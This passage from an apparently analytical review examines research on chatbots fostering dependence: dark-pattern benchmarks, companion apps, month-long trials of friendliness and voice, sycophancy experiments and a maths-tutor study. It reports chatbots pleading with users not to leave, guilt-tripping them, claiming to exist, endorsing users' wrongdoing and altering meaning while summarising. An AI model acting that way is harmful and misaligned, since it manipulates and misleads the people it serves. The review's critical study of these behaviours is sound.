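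The teasers are more troubling. They use the same trick as Jessie's "one more thing", the reply that kept people longest and annoyed them least. ChatGPT's users may not notice any manipulation, since an offer to tell them something looks like help. But the experiments with Jessie tested the trick only after users said goodbye, so they don't show how it affects someone who sees a teaser mid-conversation and hasn't tried to leave. Researchers could easily test an assistant that includes the useful fact in its answer instead.

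### Benchmarks and what they count

Kran and colleagues wrote or generated 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour for the benchmark DarkBench, and gave the same prompts to 14 models that are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o graded the answers, and all three were also among the models tested. The Gemini grader was more lenient than the other two about Gemini models' bias towards Google's products.

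The graders found dark patterns in 48% of answers. The rate varied from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while claiming only to rephrase or summarise it. The category closest to dependence, "user retention", had a rate of 77%, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Meta's Llama 3 70B.

DarkBench's 48% average is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter dark patterns, because the team wrote its prompts to elicit them. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about tools for defending users, nonetheless cites DarkBench as evidence that dark patterns are common, appearing in roughly half of conversations. The average also includes harmful answers, such as an essay in favour of starvation diets, which hardly fit the usual meaning of a dark pattern.

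"User retention" is also a misleading name, because the graders judged whether the chatbot tried to foster a sense of friendship. In one prompt, a person who has had an awful day and has nobody to talk to asks the chatbot to chat for a bit, because they "could really use a friend". Almost any kind answer would risk a bad score, while a cold refusal would score well. The test doesn't involve a user who is trying to leave, so the 77% can't be compared with the 37% for manipulative goodbyes.

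Human annotators checked 1,680 of the answers and agreed with the AI graders about user retention 81% to 88% of the time. The graders therefore seem to apply the definition much as people do, and the main problem is the definition.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) has a fairer design because it also gives credit for healthy responses. Its 368 prompts are based on Reddit posts about companionship with ChatGPT and similar systems. In one, the user says the assistant is the only one who truly understands them. An AI grader, Qwen-3, rated each answer for behaviour that encourages companionship, such as flattery, claims to have human feelings and attempts to keep the user talking. It also checked for behaviour that maintains boundaries, such as reminding users that they are talking to software or directing them to other people.

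All four models in the study encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma 3 leaned furthest towards companionship and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least, with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in between. Perhaps the most worrying behaviour the benchmark covers is a chatbot presenting itself as better than human company, which the models rarely did.

Claude and o3-mini differed in a way the averages don't show. When users spoke of friendship or love, Claude was the most likely of the four models to resist being treated as a person. When users described loneliness, grief or other troubles, Claude set as few boundaries as Gemma, while o3-mini set more. Kaffee and colleagues worry that assistants drop their boundaries when users are most vulnerable. The concern is reasonable, but a distressed person may need sympathy before being advised to see a professional,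 and one can't tell from a single reply whether that advice would have come later.

INTIMA also relied on one grader and one answer per prompt, and longer answers tended to show more of every behaviour. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used the same categories with three AI judges. The judges gave three different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases, but that figure leaves out cases where two agreed and the third did not. Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. None of these benchmarks measures how the answers affect real people.

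### Do general assistants behave like companion apps?

De Freitas and colleagues left general assistants out of their audit because companies don't market them mainly as emotional companions. So there is no comparable figure for how often ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini tries to keep users talking after they say goodbye. The other evidence suggests that companion apps use a wider range of tactics than general assistants do, and more blatant ones.

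In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues had human annotators, rather than AI graders, look for dark patterns in five companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). The annotators recorded 276. Many involved money, such as unclear prices or a large subscribe button beside a tiny cross for declining. The total depends on how many screens an app has and how strictly people judge them. Annotators disagreed about 12% of the patterns that didn't fit an established category, often because they couldn't decide when ordinary marketing became manipulation.

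All five apps used patterns that nudged users to return regularly, such as notifications or characters that expressed worry about their absence. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual currency for opening the app each day, and Linky had slot-machine games. When a researcher told Nomi that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, it answered, "Wait, please don't go!"

Joshi and colleagues' examples from general assistants are mostly milder than their examples from Replika. The general assistants used follow-up questions, default settings and notices about upgrades, while Replika's tactics included rewards for logging in every day and blurred "romantic selfies" that users had to pay to see. A mild tactic in a general assistant may still affect more people than a blatant one in a small companion app.

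The difference narrows when people use a general assistant as a partner. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with chatbots, six of whom had used general assistants. One man told his ChatGPT girlfriend that he was tired of studying. She replied that this made her wonder whether he would stop talking to her once his life got better, and he began asking about her worries instead. When a man told his Grok companion that he felt better, she invited him to say more or to let her "sweet-talk" him for a while. A DeepSeek companion told its user that it truly existed.

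The researchers recruited people because they had such relationships, and some may have asked for an affectionate or insecure partner, so the interviews can't show how often general assistants behave this way. They do show that a product that helps one user with a spreadsheet can make another feel responsible for its happiness. A company that tests only the default personality on spreadsheet tasks will miss conversations in which users feel that responsibility.

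### Patterns that nobody intended

Probably no one at OpenAI wrote the line about the tired student, so it may not be a dark pattern under Brignull's original definition, which requires an intention to trick. It could still be one under the 2021 definition if it benefits the company at the user's expense.

Joshi and colleagues have good reason to include unintended patterns. Chatbots' replies vary and can surprise their makers, but platforms also differ from one another, as the gap between PolyBuzz and Flourish shows, so the makers' choices must have some influence. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the manipulative goodbyes come from optimisation, developers' instructions or an accident of training, but a company can look for the cause in its own product.

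If intent isn't required, the rest of the definition has to distinguish dark patterns from ordinary defects. The taxonomy counts hallucinations, false statements that a chatbot presents with confidence, as dark patterns. But an assistant that gives the wrong year for a battle harms the user slightly and doesn't benefit the company, so calling this a dark pattern would make the term cover any defect. A chatbot's plea for the user to stay is a better candidate, especially on apps that show ads and can earn more from longer visits.

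An unintended pattern should therefore count if it meets the rest of the definition. Companies can no longer say that nobody warned them about goodbyes, since Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reported the findings in September 2025 and named Replika among the audited apps. That November, when Rauh and colleagues told Replika that they planned to cancel, it asked, "what's making you want to cancel our chats?" Many companies ask departing customers a similarly mild question, but most use a form, while Replika asked in the voice of someone the customer may think of as a friend.

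## Randomised trials of personality and voice

Dependence takes weeks or months to develop, so to find out whether a design causes it, researchers have to assign designs to users at random and follow the users for that long. Researchers need only a few minutes to test whether a chatbot's clingy goodbye delays users from leaving.

Two large trials have randomly assigned people to chatbots that differed in personality or voice, each for about a month. Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's personality and found that friendlier versions left people sadder when the conversations ended. Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI compared text and voice versions of ChatGPT and found that an expressive voice was associated with slightly less emotional dependence than text. The second trial provides much less evidence about personality than it appears to, although its results seem to conflict with those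 of the first.

### Setting a chatbot's friendliness

Kirk and colleagues needed a chatbot whose friendliness they could set precisely and participants couldn't change. A system prompt is a poor tool for this, since a user can simply ask the chatbot to behave differently. The team instead used a steering vector, which alters the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one chosen layer:

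steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The vector shifts the model's writing towards a trait, and the number λ (lambda) sets how strongly. A negative λ shifts the writing away from the trait.

To find the vector, the team assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one impersonal reply. They then adjusted the vector until adding it to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made impersonal replies more likely.

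The trial used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At −1 the chatbot was at its coldest and most formal, at 0 it was ordinary Llama, and at 1 it behaved most like a would-be friend. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different strengths. Their friendliness ratings rose steadily with strength, while the chatbot's coherence stayed about the same.

The steered chatbot also resisted attempts to change it. The team had simulated users ask for a different manner partway through a conversation, for example by telling the chatbot to talk like a close friend. Its score for relationship-seeking moved by less than 0.25 on a ten-point scale, while models following written instructions moved by about four points. (This test used strengths of −1.5 and 1.5, slightly beyond the range in the trial.)

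Steering the model to be friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Over that wider range, its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at the cold end to 89% at the friendly end. Ibrahim and colleagues saw the same side effect when they trained models to be warm. We therefore can't tell from the steering trial how much of its effect came from friendliness and how much from sycophancy.

### Liking and wanting

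The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person one of the five strengths and a topic, either personal and emotional matters or British policy. It also gave half of them a chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end.

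Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions a month later. They came from the same pool of volunteers, but the team didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within either one.

Kirk and colleagues took their main idea from addiction research, which distinguishes liking, the pleasure an activity gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler, for example, can feel drawn to a slot machine that has stopped being fun. The team measured liking by asking participants after every conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting by asking them each week how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

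The table shows how many points higher the friendlier versions (0.5 and 1) scored than the colder ones (−0.5 and −1) on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (no clear difference) |
| Made the user feel understood | +10.34 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.04 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
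| Seemed more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 |

The friendlier versions lost much of their advantage over the month. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Slightly more than half of this change came from higher ratings for the colder versions, which rose by 0.19 points per session, while ratings for the friendlier versions fell by 0.17.

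Sadness, by contrast, rose in every group, by about two points a week on average, and rose faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot. Some may have been sorry to finish a paid study, since 93% said they had enjoyed taking part. But the study ended for everyone, so this can't explain why users of the friendlier versions were sadder.

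In many good marriages, excitement fades while the bond grows, so the same pattern with a chatbot isn't necessarily a bad sign. But Kirk and colleagues point out that people in a healthy relationship also come to feel better understood, whereas their participants felt less understood by the chatbot each week, particularly if it was friendly.

The effect on people's intentions is perhaps more worrying, because it concerns what they will do after the trial. People who used a friendlier version for a month were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, even after the team adjusted for participants' initial answers. A single session had no clear effect on this inclination a month later.

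The team also looked for attachment in behaviour. On the last day, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it, and they were much sadder than the rest (66 points against 36). However, the friendlier versions as a group didn't receive clearly more goodbyes than the colder ones, partly because the coldest version received surprisingly many. The trial's one test of behaviour therefore supports the questionnaires only in part.

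### Moderate friendliness, memory and topic

People found the chatbot most engaging at a strength of 0.5. They also became most attached to that version and were most interested in AI companionship after using it. At full strength, the chatbot was less appealing and people became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that exaggerated displays of emotion, or invented stories about a personal life, may put people off. If so, a company could make users more attached to an overly emotional assistant by toning it down.

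Memory made little difference. The chatbots with memory received summaries of earlier conversations. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember them, people gave these versions an average of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the versions without memory. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, but it didn't make it more engaging or likeable and had no detectable effect on most other outcomes. The friendlier versions also gave people the impression of being remembered, even when they had no memory. Four weeks may be too short a test, since a chatbot has much less to remember after 20 brief chats than after two years of daily use.

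The topic of conversation mattered more than the chatbot's memory, and for some outcomes more than its personality. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on questions about wanting to consult the chatbot between sessions and acting on what it told them. The friendlier personality raised the same score by 2.7 points. Although users of a general assistant choose what to talk about, its developers can change how it responds when the conversation becomes personal.

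The friendlier versions slightly improved mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no discernible effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or on one of loneliness and social contact. People assigned to personal topics finished with very slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed about the same, so talking about feelings may have failed to help rather than done harm.

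### One extra person in 23

An average difference of six points could mean that everybody became slightly sadder or that a few people became much sadder. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked at how each person changed over the month. They fitted one line to each person's ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and another to their weekly ratings of sadness. They classed a person as having a dependency profile if liking fell while sadness rose.

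Over time, 23.0% of participants liked the chatbot less but became sadder to stop using it. Liking and sadness both rose in 45.2% and both fell in 18.1%. The remaining 13.8% liked the chatbot more but were less sad to stop.

The paper estimates that for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one extra person develops the dependency profile. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm:

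number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with friendlier versions − risk with colder versions)

A result of 23 means that the two risks differ by 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the paper's odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people would fit the profile with a friendlier chatbot and 21% with a colder one. In a group of 23, that is about six people instead of five.

The risk increased more when a friendly personality and personal topics were combined, as in a companion app. Discussing personal matters with a friendlier version produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with debating policy with a colder one. By the same arithmetic, the risks were about 27% and 18% respectively.

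"Dependency" is a strong word for what the team measured. A person could fit the profile if their liking fell and their sadness rose by tiny amounts, and the line for sadness was based on at most four answers to one question. The profile did not require craving, loss of control over use, or any harm. The 23.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people were becoming dependent. The difference between the versions is more informative because the same loose definition applied to both.

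### How friendly commercial models are

Kirk and colleagues also estimated where commercial models fall on their scale. They gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 rate each reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by almost one point per year of release. The median model from 2025 matched Llama at a strength of 0.28, about halfway between ordinary Llama and the setting with the strongest effects on people.

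The typical 2025 model was therefore well within the range in which friendliness increases attachment. However, the estimate depends on one AI judge's ratings of single replies and covers no models released in 2026. Two models with the same score might also affect people differently over a month.

The figures in the table would also overstate what most companies could achieve by making their assistants less friendly, because they compare friendly versions with deliberately cold ones, while a company might only want to reduce friendliness from 0.28 to 0. A colder assistant is still feasible, since people found it just as helpful and liked it more as they got used to it.

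### ChatGPT by text and by voice

Fang and colleagues asked people to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person at random to one of three modes:

- Text was ordinary ChatGPT with the voice feature turned off.
- The neutral voice followed a system prompt that made it professional and emotionally distant.
- The engaging voice followed a prompt that made it more expressive, in both its tone and its words.

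They also assigned each person one of three kinds of topic. Some people received a personal prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could discuss whatever they liked. Together, the assignments produced nine groups of about 109 people each.

The team measured emotional dependence with questions about craving, taken from a scale of dependence on other people and reworded to refer to a chatbot. Scores ran from 1 to 5. After adjustment for time spent with ChatGPT, people using the engaging voice finished 0.11 points lower than those using text, and people using the neutral voice finished 0.07 points lower. Both voice groups also scored slightly lower for loneliness and problematic use.

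People who used the assistant longer each day were more emotionally dependent at the end of the trial, by 0.10 points for each standard deviation of extra daily time. They were also lonelier and had less contact with other people. The advantages of voice faded as use increased, and heavy users of the neutral voice had less social contact and more problematic use than heavy users of text.

In their companion report on the trial, Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total usage time. Dependence rose significantly among the heaviest users, and the most common assignment in the top tenth was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and those who were becoming dependent for other reasons may have talked longer as a result. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that longer use causes dependence.

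Unexpectedly, people assigned personal topics finished slightly less emotionally dependent than those free to choose their topics, though also slightly lonelier. Dependence increased more steeply with time among people assigned impersonal topics. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to need a chatbot for advice and decisions rather than affection, which would be closer to practical dependence. They didn't test whether anyone had become worse at making decisions alone.

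The voice's apparent gender may matter too. The team assigned each voice user either Ember, which sounds male, or Sol, which sounds female. People whose assigned voice sounded like the opposite sex finished with scores 0.16 points higher for dependence and 0.17 points higher for loneliness. These differences are larger than those between voice and text, but they come from an exploratory analysis of many characteristics, so another team should replicate the comparison before it guides product design.

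### Why the trials seem to disagree

The text version of ChatGPT was at least as warm in its wording as the engaging voice. An automated check found empathy in about 47% of its text messages, 43% of those in the engaging voice and 29% of those in the neutral voice. Comparing the engaging voice with text therefore doesn't test whether a warm personality creates more dependence than a cold one, even though the engaging voice resembles the friendly chatbot in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

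The comparison between the two voices is the closest equivalent to the personality experiment. With time held constant, the two voices' dependence scores relative to text differed by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, which is too little to support a claim that one voice made users more dependent than the other.

Adjusting for time creates a more serious problem, because the design changed how long people talked. They spent 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If the engaging voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, holding time constant removes the effect the researchers are looking for.

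Adjusting for how long people talk to the assistant can also make voice look protective when it is harmless or harmful. Suppose keen users talk for six minutes by text and eight by voice, while dutiful users talk for four minutes by text and six by voice. Among people who talked for six minutes, the text users are keen and the voice users are dutiful. If keen people are more prone to dependence in either mode, voice will look safer even if it has no effect on dependence.

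The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a change in dependence. The average score was only 1.45 out of 5 at the first measurement, so most people were near the bottom of the scale. That measurement came after a week of use, because people can't report craving a chatbot they haven't tried. Any effect that a mode had during the first week became part of the starting score, which the analysis adjusted for. Kirk and colleagues asked about sadness, which is much milder than craving, and their participants' answers covered far more of the scale. A friendly chatbot could easily make people a little sorry to stop without making them crave it.

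Another weakness is that the team could analyse only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Many of the others dropped out, missed surveys or didn't follow the instructions. If people who disliked one mode were especially likely to leave, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

The trial by Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare versions of ChatGPT with one another but can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly among participants overall during the four weeks, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

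For these reasons, the trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence about personality. But it fixed the length of conversations, so it couldn't show whether a friendlier chatbot would have kept people talking longer. Fang and colleagues let people talk for as long as they liked, but then adjusted for how long they talked. Neither trial therefore measured the full effect of a friendly design on people who are free to use it at any hour. Measuring that would take a trial that assigns the personality, lets participants decide how much to use the chatbot, and compares dependence without adjusting for time.

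### Whether using AI makes people prefer it

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a later analysis of the MIT and OpenAI trial. It compares whom participants wanted to talk to about personal issues before and after the 28 days, a question the original reports left open. Participants could choose AI, a human, both or neither. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

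The change depended on the topics that people had discussed with ChatGPT.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI: before, after | Chose a human: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

The study had no group without a chatbot, but the group with impersonal topics partly makes up for this. Its members used ChatGPT daily through the same weeks and holidays, and their preferences hardly changed. This suggests that personal conversation with an assistant makes people more willing to have such conversations with it again. However, people in the personal group were already much more likely to choose AI at the start, and the gap was larger than chance would normally produce in groups of this size, possibly because different kinds of people dropped out of each group. The researchers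 adjusted for initial preferences, but that may not remove every difference.

Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments. People recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

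People rated the AI above the stranger only if they had wanted the AI. The AI was equally empathetic towards those who had wanted it and those who hadn't, according to an automated check, so the difference seems to come from how people received its replies. This matters for products that offer emotional support to people who came for something else.

Afterwards, Shi and colleagues asked people whom they would choose next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The researchers conclude that interacting with AI makes people more willing to choose it again.

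The study's data suggest a more hopeful interpretation. Among the people assigned to the AI, 358 of 529 (68%) had wanted AI before the conversation, and that share rose by only about two percentage points afterwards. Among those assigned to a stranger, 258 of 415 (62%) had wanted AI, and the share fell by about 17 points. Most of the gap therefore came from people discovering that they didn't mind talking to a stranger, probably because strangers were much less judgmental than people had expected.

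Neither the experiments nor the month-long trial tracked what people did afterwards. A fall in the share of people who would turn to a human is an early change one would expect if chatbots were starting to replace other people, although preferring an assistant for personal conversations isn't dependence.

### Whether companions relieve loneliness

The best evidence that companions make lonely people less lonely comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a set of studies co-written by De Freitas, who also led the research on manipulative goodbyes. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube videos did not. In another study, people used a companion daily for a week and felt less lonely after each session. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit.

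In the week-long study, loneliness also fell by 10 points in the control group, which had no companion. The user-experience website UX Tigers calculates that the companion itself accounted for only about 7 points of the drop among people who used it, with the rest perhaps due to the attention of answering a researcher's questions every day. People got about the same benefit from a single 15-minute session, so it doesn't seem to have built up over the week. Hermann, a marketing scholar whom Schoenberger interviewed about the research, describes the benefit as "momentary relief from loneliness".

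Longer trials have found less. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 students in their first term at university, when many people are lonely. Ruo-Ning Li and her colleagues had some of them text a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks. Others chatted with Sam, a chatbot the team designed as an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

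Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam did no better than the one-sentence journal, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to it. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Students were more likely to offer support in return when texting a person, and Li suspects that people need to give care as well as receive it. This would fit Monti and colleagues' argument that software can't take part in a caring relationship because it needs nothing.

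The findings are compatible if chatbots relieve loneliness for an hour but not for a month. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better when researchers ask them right after a chat. Kirk and colleagues also found a brief lift in mood but no lasting gain. People might keep coming back because the relief wears off, but these trials didn't test that. First-year students are also surrounded by potential friends, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks chatbot companions might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults.

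In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a commercial companion app, every day for 21 days or to play word games such as Wordle. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Users who most wanted social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their interactions with people. The researchers had asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have made the conversations more superficial than in ordinary use.

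*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a follow-up four weeks after the trial found the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika. Li's students were also more likely to keep texting their human partner than to keep talking to Sam. These results count against the idea that companion chatbots hook almost anyone who tries them. They are weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion for themselves, because both trials recruited volunteers and assigned them a chatbot. The word games were also a demanding comparison, because they offered a new puzzle every day and a streak to protect.

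## Experiments on flattery and on ready-made answers

The month-long trials mostly measured how people felt about a chatbot. Other researchers have tested how an assistant affects people's judgement when it takes their side, and their skills when it does their work. Flattery makes people keener to use an assistant again, but nobody has yet shown that it makes them dependent on it. The evidence about ready-made answers is stronger, because researchers can give people an exam without the assistant.

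### How often assistants side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models thousands of messages about personal matters and measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 that newer models have since replaced.

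The team took 2,000 of the messages from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In one example from the study, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

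Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of 3,027 more general requests for advice, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The study's best-known figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, appears to be the average of these three results in percentage points.

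These rates exclude replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the user's action. A typical model took a clear position on only about 29% of the requests for advice and 22% of the harmful actions, so the rates don't mean that the models praised half of all bad behaviour. The team got similar results when they also counted implicit approval.

### Certainty, apologies and the wish to return

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which the forum had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

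The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored after approving replies than after disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the reply as good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
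| Trusted the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likely to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. But half a point less willingness to apologise is still a lot for one short chat. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

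The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies. A warm, informal reply had about the same effect on certainty and willingness to apologise as a machine-like one. This suggests that this harm comes from agreement rather than friendliness, two habits that the steering trial by Kirk and colleagues mixed together. In the second experiment, the team told some people that a human had written the reply. People trusted the supposed human more, but approval swayed them just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

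The main weakness is that the experiments compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of the user, and no company would sell an assistant that disapproved of everyone. In these conflicts, disapproval at least matched what most people thought. But the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

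### Flattery against a neutral assistant

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) have since made the missing comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They tested a flattering assistant against a neutral one that presented several points of view without taking sides. Both assistants had the same instructions about tone. Cheng was on the team, and Ibrahim also led the study of training models for warmth.

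The results only partly support the earlier experiments. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering assistant didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a longer trial, users of the flattering assistant were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, although they were more certain than people whose assistant challenged them. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproving replies. But if people take neutral replies as approval, comparing flattering assistants with neutral ones will understate the effect of flattery.

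The longer trial is more relevant to dependence. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an assistant every other day or had no assistant. Most people prefer to take a personal problem to friends or family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people with the flattering assistant than among those with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted.

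People who used the flattering assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think that being easily understood by an assistant makes human company seem worse by comparison. People who used the neutral assistant felt better understood by other humans than by the AI by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points for those who used the flattering one. Those figures fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

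In one experiment, 500 people tried three unlabelled assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave objective advice. A company that followed the majority would choose flattery, although nearly half of the participants preferred one of the other two.

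Agreeing with users doesn't always make them trust an assistant more, either. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that, in earlier experiments, the effect on trust depended on the task and on how the assistant expressed its agreement.

### Is wanting to return a form of dependence?

Cheng and colleagues put "promotes dependence" in their title, but their evidence is mainly that people said they were likely to return. Approval raised this rating by about 13%. Expecting to return doesn't by itself show dependence, since people also expect to return to a good dentist. The researchers didn't check whether anyone came back, missed the chatbot or coped worse without it. "Reliance" is a better word for this result, and they used it in a caption in their 2025 preprint.

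Flattery could still lead to dependence indirectly. Someone who refuses to apologise after a quarrel may lose the friend and so have more reason to talk to the assistant. The three-week trial gives this idea some support, since people became more open to taking their problems to the AI and less happy with human company. They didn't withdraw from other people, but the trial may have been too short for friendships to end.

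In an article from Stanford (2026), Cheng worries that people will lose the skills they need in difficult social situations, which would be practical dependence. Researchers could test this by having people use a flattering or a neutral assistant for some months, then asking them to handle an awkward conversation without help. The experiments so far have measured people's opinions and intentions, not how well they deal with a quarrel.

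### A chatbot that answers and a chatbot that gives hints

Tests of practical dependence are further advanced in schools, which routinely measure ability. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, compared two chatbots for practising mathematics. PNAS published the study in 2025 under a longer title. Nearly 1,000 students in Turkey took part, according to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*.

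After a lesson from their teacher, the students worked through practice problems. One group used a plain chat interface to GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. Another used a version of GPT-4 instructed to help students find the answer without giving it away. A third group had only their notes and textbook. All the students then took an exam without any help.

During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, while students who had used the hint-giving tutor largely avoided this loss. The researchers concluded that students had used the plain chatbot as a crutch. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they let it solve the problems and didn't learn the mathematics well enough to solve problems alone.

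This is unusually good evidence about a design choice because both chatbots used GPT-4, and the researchers assigned students at random and gave them all the same exam. The difference in exam scores must therefore come from how the researchers set up the chatbots. The alternative is feasible, since the team built it mostly by writing a better prompt. Compared with that alternative, a chatbot that hands over answers has a built-in tendency to leave students less able to do the work themselves, at least when they are practising for an exam.

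The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of hints, however, because the hint-giving tutor also drew on advice from teachers, which may have made its help more accurate or better suited to the lesson. A general assistant can withhold answers in any subject, but it would usually have to do so without a teacher's notes.

The practice scores are also a reason to be wary of judging an assistant by how well people do while using it. Students with the hint-giving tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as students without AI, but this advantage didn't carry over to the exam.

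### Giving up sooner

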